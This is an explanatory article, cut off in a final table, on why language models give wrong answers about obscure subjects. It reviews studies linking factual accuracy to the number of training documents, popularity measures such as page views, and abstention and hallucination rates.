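# Rare facts and hallucination: why language models get obscure subjects wrong

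## What a rare fact is, and what can go wrong when a model is asked about one

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Many people now use models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the way they once used an encyclopedia. These models mostly answer correctly about famous people, large cities and major events. They give wrong answers much more often about obscure subjects, such as a village church or a minor painter, and a wrong answer usually reads as fluently as a right one. Researchers call a false statement that a model presents as fact a *hallucination*. Models do worse on obscure subjects in large part because the text they learned from covers a few subjects at enormous length and most subjects hardly at all.

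### From text to stored facts

The first and largest stage of training is *pretraining*. Developers collect a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, and train the model to predict each next piece of it. If the text contains the sentence "Dante was born in Florence", the model takes the first four words and assigns a probability to every piece of text in its vocabulary. The training procedure then adjusts the model's *parameters*, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that "Florence" gets slightly more probability the next time. BLOOM, an openly available model from 2022, has 176 billion parameters.

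Whatever the model retains from the sentence is stored in its parameters, not in a table. The developers could delete all the training text after pretraining, and anything the model could still produce about Dante would come from those parameters. They can hold only a limited amount of information, which researchers measure in bits per parameter.

A *fact* links a subject to a value through a *relation*. In the fact that Dante was born in Florence, Dante is the subject, place of birth is the relation and Florence is the value. Dante is an *entity*, meaning a particular person, place, work or organisation. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) used this three-part form, taken from databases, for an early test of what language models retain. They left the value out of a sentence, as in "Dante was born in ___", and checked whether the model ranked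 the right word first. Their strongest model, BERT-large, had 340 million parameters, which is very small by present standards. It learned from English Wikipedia and a collection of books by filling in blanks instead of predicting the next word.

One of the examples that Petroni and colleagues picked at random concerns the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, a Baroque composer whom few people outside music history have heard of. He was born in Florence. BERT-large ranked Rome and Florence equal first, each with a log probability of −1.8, followed by Naples (−1.9), Milan (−2.4) and Bologna (−2.5). If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, Rome and Florence get about 17% each, Naples 15%, Milan 9% and Bologna 8%. That is roughly what one would guess about any Italian musician from the name alone. Petroni and colleagues found that BERT-large generally produced a value of the correct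 type even when the value was wrong. It ranked the right birthplace first in 16.1% of 2,937 cases.

The example of a single composer cannot show that rarity was the problem. Better evidence comes from *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022), which found that accuracy rises with the number of training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. The paper calls these *relevant documents*. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", a relevant document mentions both Dante and Florence. It may not give his birthplace (an article on his exile from the city would also count), so the number of relevant documents only estimates the number of *exposures*, the times the fact itself appears in the training text in any wording. The test was *closed-book*, meaning the model had no documents or search to use.

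A rare fact can also be about a well-known entity. Many pages mention Dante, but far fewer mention that he enrolled in Florence's guild of physicians and apothecaries. For an obscure figure like Conti, nearly every fact is rare, including his birthplace.

### How unevenly text mentions things

The best-known example of this pattern is word frequency. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, "the" occurs 69,971 times, "of" 36,411 times and "and" 28,852 times. "Of" is about half as frequent as "the", and "and" is somewhat more than a third as frequent. Zipf's law, named after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, is the rule of thumb that an item's frequency is roughly proportional to one over its rank, so the tenth item occurs about a tenth as often as the first.

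Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, describe the information in web-scale text as following approximately the same kind of curve. To see what this implies, take a million entities and let the most-mentioned one have a million mentions. The entity at rank r then has 1,000,000/r mentions, and the last one has a single mention. The share of all mentions that goes to the top k entities out of N is

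H(k) / H(N), where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

For large n, this sum is close to the natural logarithm of n plus 0.577. H(1,000,000) is 14.39 and H(100) is 5.19, so the top 100 entities account for 36% of all mentions.

| Most-mentioned entities | Share of all entities | Mentions of the last one in the group | Share of all mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 | 6.9% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 100,000 | 20.4% |
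| 100 | 0.01% | 10,000 | 36.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 52.0% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 68.0% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 10 | 84.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 1 | 100% |

Each row after the first few adds about 16 percentage points, although it takes in ten times as many entities as the row above. The bottom half of the list, 500,000 entities with one or two mentions apiece, accounts for less than 5% of total mentions. Real collections of text will depart from the formula, as "and" does in the Brown Corpus, and the table is not a measurement of any training set. But with any curve of this general shape, almost all the text concerns a small minority of the things one could ask about. Single facts are rarer still than entities, since the ten mentions of a person at rank 100,000 have to cover the birthplace, the dates, the works and everything else.

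### Where the long tail begins

The *long tail* is the very large number of entities and facts that each appear rarely, while the *head* is the few that appear often. There is no sharp boundary between them. Badhe and colleagues report that the literature has no stable, agreed definition of the long tail, and they consider this one of the main obstacles to progress.

Most definitions start from a count. *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?* (2025) puts a fact in the tail if |D(s, o)| < α, where D(s, o) is the set of training documents that mention both the subject s and the object o (the value), and α is a threshold the researcher picks beforehand. Kandpal and colleagues used a threshold of 100 relevant documents in one analysis. In the table above, a threshold of 100 mentions would put 99% of entities in the tail, with 32% of the mentions, and a threshold of 10 would put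 90% of entities there, with 16% of the mentions. The choice of threshold therefore affects how much text counts as tail, but most entities are in the tail either way.

Counting requires access to the training text, which the developers of most commercial models do not publish. Researchers commonly use a popularity measure instead, a public figure that should rise and fall with the unknown count. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a test that generates its questions from a large database of facts, combines seven such figures, including page views and the length of the entity's encyclopedia article. The researchers estimate the difficulty of each question rather than set a cut-off, because they think a few fixed levels of difficulty group unlike questions together.

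Another approach, used in *In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023), treats statements as long-tail when a language model gives them low probability. This needs no training text, but a statement can get a low probability for reasons other than rarity. Such statements also turned out to be hard to get on request. The study tried ten instructions like "use less frequent terms", and the supposedly rare statements that GPT-4 wrote still overlapped with ordinary ones.

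Badhe and colleagues argue that a fact must be infrequent to belong to the tail, but that infrequency alone is not enough. They sort rare knowledge by what makes it rare: the language or dialect, the culture or region, the specialist field, and time. They are right to include specialist fields, because a fact that hardly appears on the general web may be basic to contract law or materials science, just as Conti is a familiar name to historians of Viennese court music. But their category of time mixes two problems. Some history is rare because little of it has reached the web, while an event after the end of a model's training data does not appear in that data at all, however famous it has since become.

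### Four outcomes of a question

A model asked for Conti's birthplace can answer "Florence", which is right, "Rome", which is wrong, or "Tuscany", which is true but less specific than the question requires. It can also say that it does not know, which is called an *abstention*. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a closed-book test of 6,000 specialist questions, uses these four categories. One question asks for the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is incorrect. A response that the model is "not certain of the exact value" without a source to check counts as not attempted.

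The borders between the categories depend on the grading rules. Jackson and colleagues mark "1.5" as incorrect when the right software version is "1.5.0", although one could argue for partial credit. An answer like "I don't know, but it could be A or B" counts as not attempted, even if one of the two names is right. The question set from which Kandpal and colleagues took the Dante example accepts "Italy" as a valid answer to "In what city was the poet Dante born?"

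Wrong answers also differ in kind. A model may have the right Conti but the wrong city, or it may have confused him with someone else. A one-word answer doesn't show which mistake the model made, so Robertson and colleagues ask for an overview of about 200 words that must include three particular facts. They first compare the overview with a description of the entity to see whether the model is writing about the right one, and only then check each of the three facts.

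Two numbers summarise the outcomes. With c for correct answers, p for partially correct, i for incorrect and a for abstentions, Jackson and colleagues define

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a).

The second formula gives the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. Suppose two models are each asked the same 100 questions about the birthplaces of little-known composers. Model A always names a place, while Model B often answers "I don't know."

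| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 40 |
| Partly right | 5 | 5 |
| Wrong | 55 | 20 |
| Abstention | 0 | 35 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 40% |
| Hallucination rate | 92% | 33% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 55% | 20% |

The two models have the same accuracy, but Model B's answers are more reliable. When Model A gives an answer, it is fully right 40% of the time, compared with 62% (40 out of 65) for Model B. The last two rows also show why figures from different studies should be compared with care. Some researchers divide the wrong answers by all questions, while others divide them by only the questions the model failed to get right, and both may call the result a hallucination rate.

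Real models differ in the same way. In the tests by Jackson and colleagues, Grok 4 and GPT-5 (at its high reasoning setting) both reached 39% accuracy, the highest of any model, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Out of every 100 questions, that makes about 39 wrong answers for Grok 4 and 49 for GPT-5. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, got far fewer questions right but also made fewer false statements, with 16% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 26%, or about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Newer models have since replaced all three. A low hallucination rate does not prove that a model knows much, because a model that abstained on every question would have a rate of zero.

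Abstention matters most for obscure subjects because models answer fewer questions about them correctly. If a model gets 95 of 100 questions about famous people right, it can give at most 5 wrong answers, even if it never abstains. If it gets 20 of 100 right about obscure people, it can give anywhere from 0 to 80 wrong answers, depending on how often it abstains.

Models still differ widely in how often they abstain when they can't give the right answer. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic and English models, reports a "non-hallucination rate", the share of responses without a correct answer in which the model abstains. By the developers' own measurements, all six Jais 3 models mostly abstained on short factual questions they could not answer correctly. Most of the open models in the comparison, and two of the three leading commercial-grade ones, guessed on almost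 every such question.

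## Accuracy against the number of training documents

To plot accuracy against rarity, researchers need to know how much training text there is on each question. Kandpal and colleagues made one of the first large counts in 2022, using models whose training text was public, and presented it in 2023 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Those models are now several generations old, but researchers have since repeated the measurement on newer open models. Some have also changed the training text to test whether models lack knowledge because the documents are missing.

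### Counting the documents for a question

The count covered 2.1 terabytes of text in five collections. The largest were the Pile (825 GB of mostly English text from 22 sources), the English part of ROOTS (490 GB) and C4, a filtered collection of English web pages (305 GB). A text search for the city of Florence would also find people called Florence, so Kandpal and colleagues used an entity linker, a program that uses context to work out which entity a name refers to. They ran it for about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores and stored, for every entity, a list of the documents that mention it.

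The questions came from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, and Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. For each question, the researchers went through four steps:

1. They ran the linker on the question together with all its accepted answers, because the extra text made the linking more accurate.
2. They took the most common entity among the accepted answers as the answer entity. For the Dante question this is Florence, which two of the three accepted answers name.
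3. Of the entities in the question, they chose the one that shares the most documents with the answer entity, in this case Dante.
4. They counted the documents that appear on both lists. If Dante were in documents 3, 8 and 21, and Florence in 3, 21, 40 and 55, the count would be 2.

The third step picks the pairing with the highest count, so questions that name several entities tend to get higher counts. The researchers also dropped every question with a count of zero, since a zero probably meant the linker had made a mistake. Their curves therefore start at one document and cannot show what a model does when its training text never mentions the fact.

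To check the accuracy of the counts, Kandpal and colleagues sampled 300 TriviaQA questions and read one document counted as relevant to each. Of these documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained some relevant information, and the other 40% were no help. If those shares hold everywhere, a question with ten documents counted as relevant has about three that give the answer. The shares may not hold for rare facts, because most TriviaQA questions have between 100 and 100,000 such documents and the sample will mostly reflect those questions.

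### What the curves look like

Kandpal and colleagues tested two main families of models. The GPT-Neo models, trained on the Pile, have between 125 million and 20 billion parameters, and the BLOOM models, trained on ROOTS, have between 560 million and 176 billion. Each prompt contained four sample questions with answers, followed by the test question. The researchers counted a model's answer as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted answer. They grouped the questions by number of relevant documents, in powers of ten (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), and left out groups with fewer than 500 questions.

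The largest BLOOM model answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant training documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000, a gain of roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in relevant documents. The curves for GPT-Neo and for Natural Questions have the same shape, although BLOOM's accuracy is lower overall on Natural Questions. Accuracy also depends on model size. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest.

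Kandpal and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models, whose training text is secret. They estimated the document counts by scaling up those from OpenWebText, a smaller public collection. This is reasonable because questions that are well covered in one web collection tend to be well covered in others. The trend was similar, but they reported it in an appendix and warned that the counts were rough estimates.

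A model that scores 25% at ten documents may have stored fewer than a quarter of these facts, because some of its right answers could be plausible guesses, like naming a large Italian city as the birthplace of an Italian composer. The curves don't distinguish such guesses from recalled facts.

### Why both entities have to be in the document

Counting the documents that mention Dante would be much easier than counting those that mention both Dante and Florence. Kandpal and colleagues tested such single-entity counts and found that accuracy rose with the number of documents mentioning the question entity, and with the number mentioning the answer entity. But among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither count predicted accuracy.

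The likely reason is that famous entities share documents with many others. If Dante appears in many documents, Dante and Florence usually appear together in many too, so the count for Dante alone can serve as a proxy for the joint count, which is the one that matters. The proxy fails when the joint count is low. Thousands of pages about Dante don't help a model learn about his guild membership if hardly any of them mention the guild.

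Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, confirmed this with a more careful count. They trained small models, of up to 1 billion parameters, on English Wikipedia after marking which entity each name, nickname and pronoun referred to, so a passage that calls the Buffalo Bills "the team" counts as a mention of them. The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer tracked accuracy better than page views or the count for either entity alone. On PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure facts, their models scored 7.4% overall but 66% on questions whose subject and answer often appear together. OLMo-2-1B, an open 1-billion-parameter model trained on far more text, scored 13.9% and 74%.

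Gottesman and colleagues found that at least 97% of matches were correct with their marking method, compared with as few as 27% when they searched for names and nicknames as plain strings. Many earlier counts rely on string searches, so they are probably quite noisy, which would tend to make the link between the number of documents and accuracy look weaker than it is.

*MemoReason* (2026) gave a model documents to read, replaced the real names with invented ones, and checked whether accuracy fell more when the real names were common in the training text. Over 100 documents, it found no clear relationship (correlation −0.10, 95% interval −0.25 to 0.03). This may be partly because the study averaged the counts of individual names. The task is also quite different from recalling a fact, so the result provides little evidence about pairs of names.

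### Newer models and facts the corpus lacks

Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, dealt with two problems in the original count, the irrelevant documents and the missing zeros. They worked with nanochat, a family of small models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of 97 million educational web documents. For each question they retrieved the 100 best-matching documents, kept those that contained the answer string, and had another language model check whether each passage answered the question. The check was needed because an answer can appear in an unrelated passage. For a question on the subject of a Justin Bieber song, for example, the search found the answer, Rihanna, in a passage about Icelandic musicians.

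For the models with about 2 billion parameters, accuracy more than doubled between questions with 1 to 5 verified documents and questions with 51 or more. The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, showed no such trend, and Gu and colleagues suggest that they lack the capacity to memorise. That may be so, but these models also scored below 9% when they were given a passage containing the answer, so they could barely do the task at all.

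On questions with no verified document, one of the larger models got 0.8% right on Natural Questions and 1.5% on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. On questions with at least one verified document, the same model scored 19.6% and 11.4%. The comparison is not perfectly fair, because some of the unsupported questions are bad ones, such as who won "last year's" college basketball title, and the search may have missed documents outside its top 100. Still, a model of this size evidently gets very few such questions right by guessing, which makes it more likely that its right answers elsewhere come from its training text.

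Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*. They asked OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, about 1,197 facts in 12 languages, and counted the training documents that contained both the subject and the answer. The logarithm of the count and the probability of a correct answer had a correlation of 0.93. This overstates how well the count predicts a single answer, because the probability has to be calculated over a group of facts, which averages out whatever makes individual facts easy or hard. The figure also pools the languages, and the model usually handles languages with few documents badly in general. However, the trend also appeared within individual languages.

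Liu and colleagues then tried to predict whether the model would get each fact right. In English, the best rule was to predict success for any fact with at least 108 documents, and it was right 82% of the time. A rule that always predicted success would have done almost as well, because the model knew about 80% of the English facts. Only seven of the best rule's errors were facts below the threshold that the model got right. The rest, which works out to roughly 200, were facts with 108 or more documents that the model got wrong, so plenty of text about a fact does not guarantee that the model can produce it. The English part of this set has too few rare facts to show much about them.

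The model got some rare facts right in other languages because it had learned them in English. The best rule for Catalan, with a threshold of 2,506 documents, was right only 63% of the time, and the model answered correctly on 384 facts below the threshold. So counting documents in only one language can miss the text from which the model learned a fact. Liu and colleagues found that this transfer was limited and mostly involved certain relations between named entities.

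Gottesman and colleagues saw similar exceptions during training, when they tested their largest model at regular intervals. It learned 8% of the facts that had appeared only 1 to 10 times in an interval, and forgot 5.2% of those that had appeared more than 1,000 times. They also found that frequent facts were more likely to be recalled correctly when the text named both entities instead of using a pronoun or a description. Two facts with the same number of documents may therefore differ in how clearly those documents state them.

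### Whether rare questions are simply harder

This evidence is correlational. Questions about obscure subjects may be harder because they are awkwardly worded or require overly exacting answers, in which case a model would do badly on them however much text about those subjects it had seen.

Kandpal and colleagues answered this objection with human data. Five people had labelled each question in a subset of Natural Questions. The researchers used four people's answers as the key and marked the fifth person's against it. Human accuracy was highest on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. The researchers suggest that questions about rare subjects tend to ask for simple facts, and that the Wikipedia articles on those subjects are shorter and easier to search.

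But the people had the Wikipedia page in front of them, so their scores measure reading rather than memory. GPT-Neo models showed the same pattern as the humans when they were given the right paragraph to read. This is good evidence that the rare questions are not badly written or unusually hard to understand. Rare facts could still be harder to memorise for some other reason, such as unfamiliar names. Testing this requires changing what the model reads in training and seeing whether its answers change.

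### Taking documents away

Kandpal and colleagues trained two models, each with 4.8 billion parameters. They trained the first on all of C4. Then they sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each group (1 to 10 relevant documents, 10 to 100 and so on), deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained the second model from scratch on what was left. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, while both did about equally poorly on questions that originally had few.

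The result suggests a causal link, but the design has a serious weakness. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse in general. The researchers tried to allow for this by looking only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but a generally weaker model will do worse on those questions too. If the second model lost a tenth of all its correct answers because of the shorter training, its accuracy would drop from 60% to 54% on well-covered questions and from 10% to 9% on rare ones, which is the same pattern on a smaller scale. A slight overall loss probably can't account for a large drop, but measuring that loss requires questions whose documents were not deleted. With only 100 questions per group, chance can also easily shift an accuracy near 50% by five points.

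The experiment provides the least evidence about rare facts, because the first model already got most of those questions wrong and had few correct answers to lose. Almost all the evidence of a causal effect comes from well-covered facts, where removing thousands of documents led to wrong answers on questions the first model had answered correctly.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made smaller, more controlled changes to the training data. Their paper, *Rewriting History*, notes that removals on the scale of Kandpal's also change how often words occur and what subjects the text covers. They used copies of OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, saved early in training. They found facts that a model had learned between one saved copy and the next, such as the capital of Greece. Then they went back to the earlier copy, replaced the documents from that stretch of training that mentioned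 both entities in the fact with unrelated ones, and repeated the stretch. The replacements affected between 0.5% and 4.7% of the documents. They ran each version five times because even identical runs gave slightly different results.

Removing the documents lowered accuracy on the chosen facts but barely changed it on all other facts, a comparison the earlier experiment lacked. Moving such documents earlier in training made the model improve on the chosen facts sooner. Even after the removals, accuracy was still 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above what a model would get by always choosing the most common answer for the relation. The learning disappeared completely only when the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either entity, between 17.3% and 43.7% of the total.

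So documents that mention both entities are only part of the cause of the learning. Nadkarni and colleagues left all earlier training data unchanged, and Greece and Athens may have appeared together there. The model may also have combined information from several documents to learn the fact. The complete loss after the larger swap seems to conflict with Kandpal's finding that single-entity counts predict nothing when the pair is rare. Both results could be true if a model needs ordinary text about Athens to make use of a sentence linking it to Greece, but cannot learn the link from the ordinary text alone. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

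*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) controls for the amount of text. The researchers took a model that had already learned facts from English and trained it further on Persian. In one version, they removed Persian text that carried the tested facts, which made up 8.50% of all tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads). In another, they removed 7.79% of tokens at random but kept the evidence for the facts. Based on this comparison, they attribute the drop in recall to the missing evidence rather than the smaller amount of text.

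### Adding facts at random

Removal experiments are limited to facts already in the text, and common facts may differ from rare ones in many ways besides frequency. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Hubble* by adding text instead. They wrote biographies of invented people, took questions from existing tests, including PopQA, and randomly assigned each item to appear in the training text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They first deleted any training documents that already matched the items. Because the assignment was random, the items inserted 256 times are no easier on average than those inserted once, so a difference in recall must come from the repetition. The additions made up at most 0.08% of the training text and did not harm the models' general abilities.

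Recall rose with the number of insertions. For models trained on 100 billion tokens, even a single insertion raised accuracy on the PopQA questions. This is the strongest evidence that repetition itself causes the rise in accuracy, and unlike the retraining on C4, it covers small counts. However, most of the inserted items were exact copies, whereas a real fact appears in different wordings and often in passing.

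The same experiment shows that the number of documents a model needs to learn a fact depends on the model and the corpus. Wei and colleagues inserted the same text into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and the models trained on the larger corpus remembered it less well on nearly every test. The model with 8 billion parameters also needed fewer repetitions than the one with 1 billion. Liu's threshold of 108 documents therefore applies only to one model and one corpus. Copies lie further apart in a larger corpus, and *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) hypothesizes that beyond a certain spacing, a model loses what it gained from one copy before training reaches the next.

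## Popularity as a substitute for counting

Most studies of obscure subjects sort their questions by a popularity measure instead of a document count, on the assumption that the subjects people look up most are also the ones the web covers most. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) chose page views partly because anyone can download them from Wikipedia, whereas counting documents requires linking entities across billions of tokens, which takes a lot of computing power. They also wanted a measure that depends only on the question, so that developers could decide in advance when to rely on the model's memory.

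### What each measure counts

Page views count how often people open an article, but a model learns from what people write. An actor in a new television series may draw a million views in a month while the web holds little about her beyond cast lists. Conversely, thousands of pages on weather and property prices can name a small town whose article hardly anyone opens. Views also change over time, as Mallen and colleagues warn, so this year's figures may be a poor match for a model whose training text is several years old.

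Another measure is the number of statements about an entity in Wikidata, the public database that accompanies Wikipedia. Famous people usually have more statements, but a volunteer who uploads an astronomical catalogue can give an obscure asteroid a dozen at once.

Some researchers instead count the links to an entity's Wikipedia article, the method used to choose subjects for EntityQuestions, a question set from 2021. Wikipedia's style guide recommends linking only the first mention in each article, so an article that follows it adds one link to Dante's count even if it names him fifty times. Gottesman and colleagues marked about 400 million mentions of entities in English Wikipedia, of which 115 million were hyperlinks. About 3 million of their 7.3 million entities had no links.

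Each of the three figures belongs to one entity, but a question often contains only a name that several entities share. When Mallen and colleagues asked GPT-3 "In what country is Pierre?", they meant the capital of South Dakota, but the model answered France. In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996. The answer was Stuart Woods, but even with the year in the question, GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with the same title.

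Most studies also use figures from English Wikipedia. A singer known to most people in Bangladesh may get as few page views there as a forgotten English singer. Her low count may fairly reflect how much English text there is about her, but it leaves out the Bengali text a model could also have learned from.

### PopQA

Mallen and colleagues built PopQA because popular subjects dominated the existing question sets. They created about 14,000 questions by taking facts from Wikidata in 16 relations, such as occupation, director and capital, and putting each into a fixed template like "Who was the director of [subject]?" A random draw would have produced almost only obscure subjects, so they favoured subjects whose names appeared more often in a sample of web text. PopQA therefore covers a wide range of popularity, but it does not show how common obscure subjects are.

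They tested ten models and counted a response as correct if it contained an accepted answer. The strongest, a version of GPT-3 called davinci-003, got about 34% of all questions right but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least-viewed subjects, which implies about 40% on the rest. GPT-Neo with 20 billion parameters got 25% right overall and 16% on the same 4,000, which implies about 28% on the rest.

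The correlation between the logarithm of page views and a correct answer was roughly 0.4 for davinci-003 and 0.1 for a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters. Correlations for single questions are bound to be lower than those for groups of facts, where Liu and colleagues found 0.93. If questions were spread evenly across the popularity range, and the chance of a right answer rose steadily from 10% at the bottom to 70% at the top, the correlation for single questions would still be only about 0.35.

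### Head, torso and tail

Sun and colleagues wrote 18,171 questions about films, books, academic research and general subjects. They ranked the entities by traffic where they had that data, such as votes on IMDb, and otherwise by density, such as the number of facts a database holds about an entity. They divided each ranking into three bands, each with a third of the total popularity. For films, the *head* contained 767 titles, the *torso* another 4,113 and the *tail* the remaining 7.5 million. For general subjects, which they ranked by density, the head contained 1.3% of entities and the torso 15.8%.

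The models were told to answer "unsure" when they were not confident. The table shows the results for two of the 16 models. "Wrong" includes partly wrong answers. The last column is the number of wrong answers divided by all answers given.

| Model and band | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, head | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.4% | 37% |
| GPT-4, torso | 33.4% | 19.7% | 46.9% | 37% |
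| GPT-4, tail | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% | 46% |
| Llama 2 (70B), head | 16.2% | 30.3% | 53.5% | 65% |
| Llama 2 (70B), torso | 13.2% | 33.0% | 53.8% | 71% |
| Llama 2 (70B), tail | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% | 86% |

GPT-4 gave fewer wrong answers about tail entities than about head entities because it abstained much more often. Llama 2 abstained about equally often in every band, so its wrong answers increased as its right answers decreased. For both models, an answer about a tail entity was less likely to be right than an answer about a head entity.

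The bands are relative to each domain, which makes them hard to compare across domains. GPT-4 correctly answered 15.8% of questions about head entities in academic research, but 27.3% of those about tail entities in the general set. On films, its accuracy was 59.3% in the head, 55.0% in the torso and 10.9% in the tail. The sudden drop in the tail probably reflects how the bands were cut, since the film tail contains 99.94% of all titles, including many that almost nobody has rated. On books, GPT-4 did slightly better in the torso (24.3%) than in the head (22.8%).

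### The type of fact matters too

In PopQA, the models were fairly accurate on questions about a subject's country, and their accuracy did not rise with the subject's popularity. Mallen and colleagues think the models often guessed, since a name can reveal a country. For relations with few possible values, such as colour, a model can also do well by repeating the most common one. Accuracy was low overall for directors and authors, which are harder to guess, but in the larger models it rose clearly with page views.

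In EntityQuestions, accuracy on questions about capitals was higher for the least and most popular subjects than for those in between. This happened because many of the least popular subjects had names containing the answer, such as "canton of Marseille-Belsunce", whose capital is Marseille.

An unknown part of davinci-003's 19% accuracy on the least popular questions comes from these guesses, and the same model would have produced a flatter curve on a question set with more countries and fewer directors.

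A relation's popularity seems to matter less than how guessable its values are. Sun and colleagues compared popular and unpopular relations in their general questions, and 13 of the 16 models were more accurate on the popular ones, though often only slightly. GPT-4 scored 42.9% on popular relations and 36.8% on unpopular ones, while ChatGPT did better on the unpopular ones (22.3% against 18.6%).

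### Popularity beside a real count

For the models that Gottesman and colleagues trained, the number of Wikipedia passages that mention both the subject and the answer tracked PopQA accuracy better than page views of either one. The same was true of three other open models, OLMo-2-1B, Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B, even though they learned from far more than Wikipedia and the count is only a proxy for how often they saw the two together.

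The comparison uses accuracy curves without correlation coefficients, so it doesn't give a single figure for how much better the joint count is. Pythia-1.4B answered only 8.7% of all PopQA questions correctly, but 67% of those with a high joint count. For SmolLM2-1.7B, the figures were 14.9% and 73%, respectively.

Users cannot benefit from the joint count's advantage, because computing the count requires knowing the right answer. Someone who wants to know where a composer was born cannot count the documents that mention both the composer and the unknown city, but can look up the composer's page views.

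A fact about a popular subject can also appear less often than a fact about an obscure one. Dante's membership of the guild of physicians and apothecaries, for example, may be mentioned less often than Conti's work in Vienna, which is probably the best-known fact about Conti.

| | Dante's guild | Conti's place of work |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly page views of the subject | 100,000 | 500 |
| Documents that mention the subject | 200,000 | 300 |
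| Documents that mention both subject and value | 40 | 200 |

Conti's fact has five times the joint count of Dante's, although the question about Dante should be much easier judging by page views, of which he has 200 times as many. A model that followed the curve of the largest BLOOM model (25% accuracy at ten documents, plus ten points for every tenfold increase) would get about 38% of facts like Conti's place of work right, and about 31% of facts like Dante's guild.

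Sorting by page views would put the guild question in the same band as Dante's birthplace. PopQA contains few such detailed questions about famous people, because most of its 16 relations are basic attributes such as occupation, birthplace or author. Its curve is therefore probably too optimistic for them.

Popular subjects also tend to have more distinct facts, so the available text is divided among more of them. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) measured a topic's popularity by the number of scholarly works on it. They note that this measure does not separate how often texts repeat a fact from how many different facts there are.

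### Bengali subjects

In *From Facts to Folklore*, Chowdhury, Haque and colleagues (2025) tested whether the pattern holds in Bengali, which has over 250 million speakers but relatively little text for training. They started from the Bengali Wikipedia page on Bangladesh and followed links to collect 5,265 terms. A language model then used each term's article to write a question with that term as the answer. They sorted the terms into five equal groups by average monthly page views in 2024.

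Accuracy rose with popularity for all six models tested. Without supporting text, overall scores ranged from 27% for Mistral Small 3.1 to 38% for GPT-4o. The models also did worse on cultural terms than on others. Entertainment was the weakest category for every model, with scores of 12% to 24%.

The page views here are for the answer, whereas PopQA uses page views for the subject. A model that tends to produce well-known names will therefore do better in the popular groups even when it is guessing. Accuracy also generally rose with popularity when the models were given the relevant passage, although it dipped slightly in the most popular group. Memory can't explain that rise. Questions about popular terms may have been clearer, or their answers may have had fewer alternative spellings. Spelling matters because Chowdhury and colleagues accepted only answers that contained the exact term.

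### Reasoning about rare entities

When questions require reasoning as well as recall, models might do worse on obscure entities simply because those questions call for harder reasoning. *CommonWhy* (Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner, 2026) controlled for this by using the same general rules for well-known and obscure entities. One rule is that people do not need a visa for an event abroad if the host country exempts their nationality. The researchers filled the rules with entities from Wikidata to make 15,000 "why" questions, then split the questions into equal halves by the number of Wikidata statements about their entities. One question is why An Chang-ok could not have voted for Choi Kyu-hah to become president of South Korea. An acceptable answer is that An was born in 2003, long after Choi took office in 1979.

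| Model | Correct, popular half | Correct, obscure half | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 68.5% | 67.9% | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5% | 57.1% | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 43.8% | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.4% | 39.2% | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.6% | 40.9% | 0.7 |

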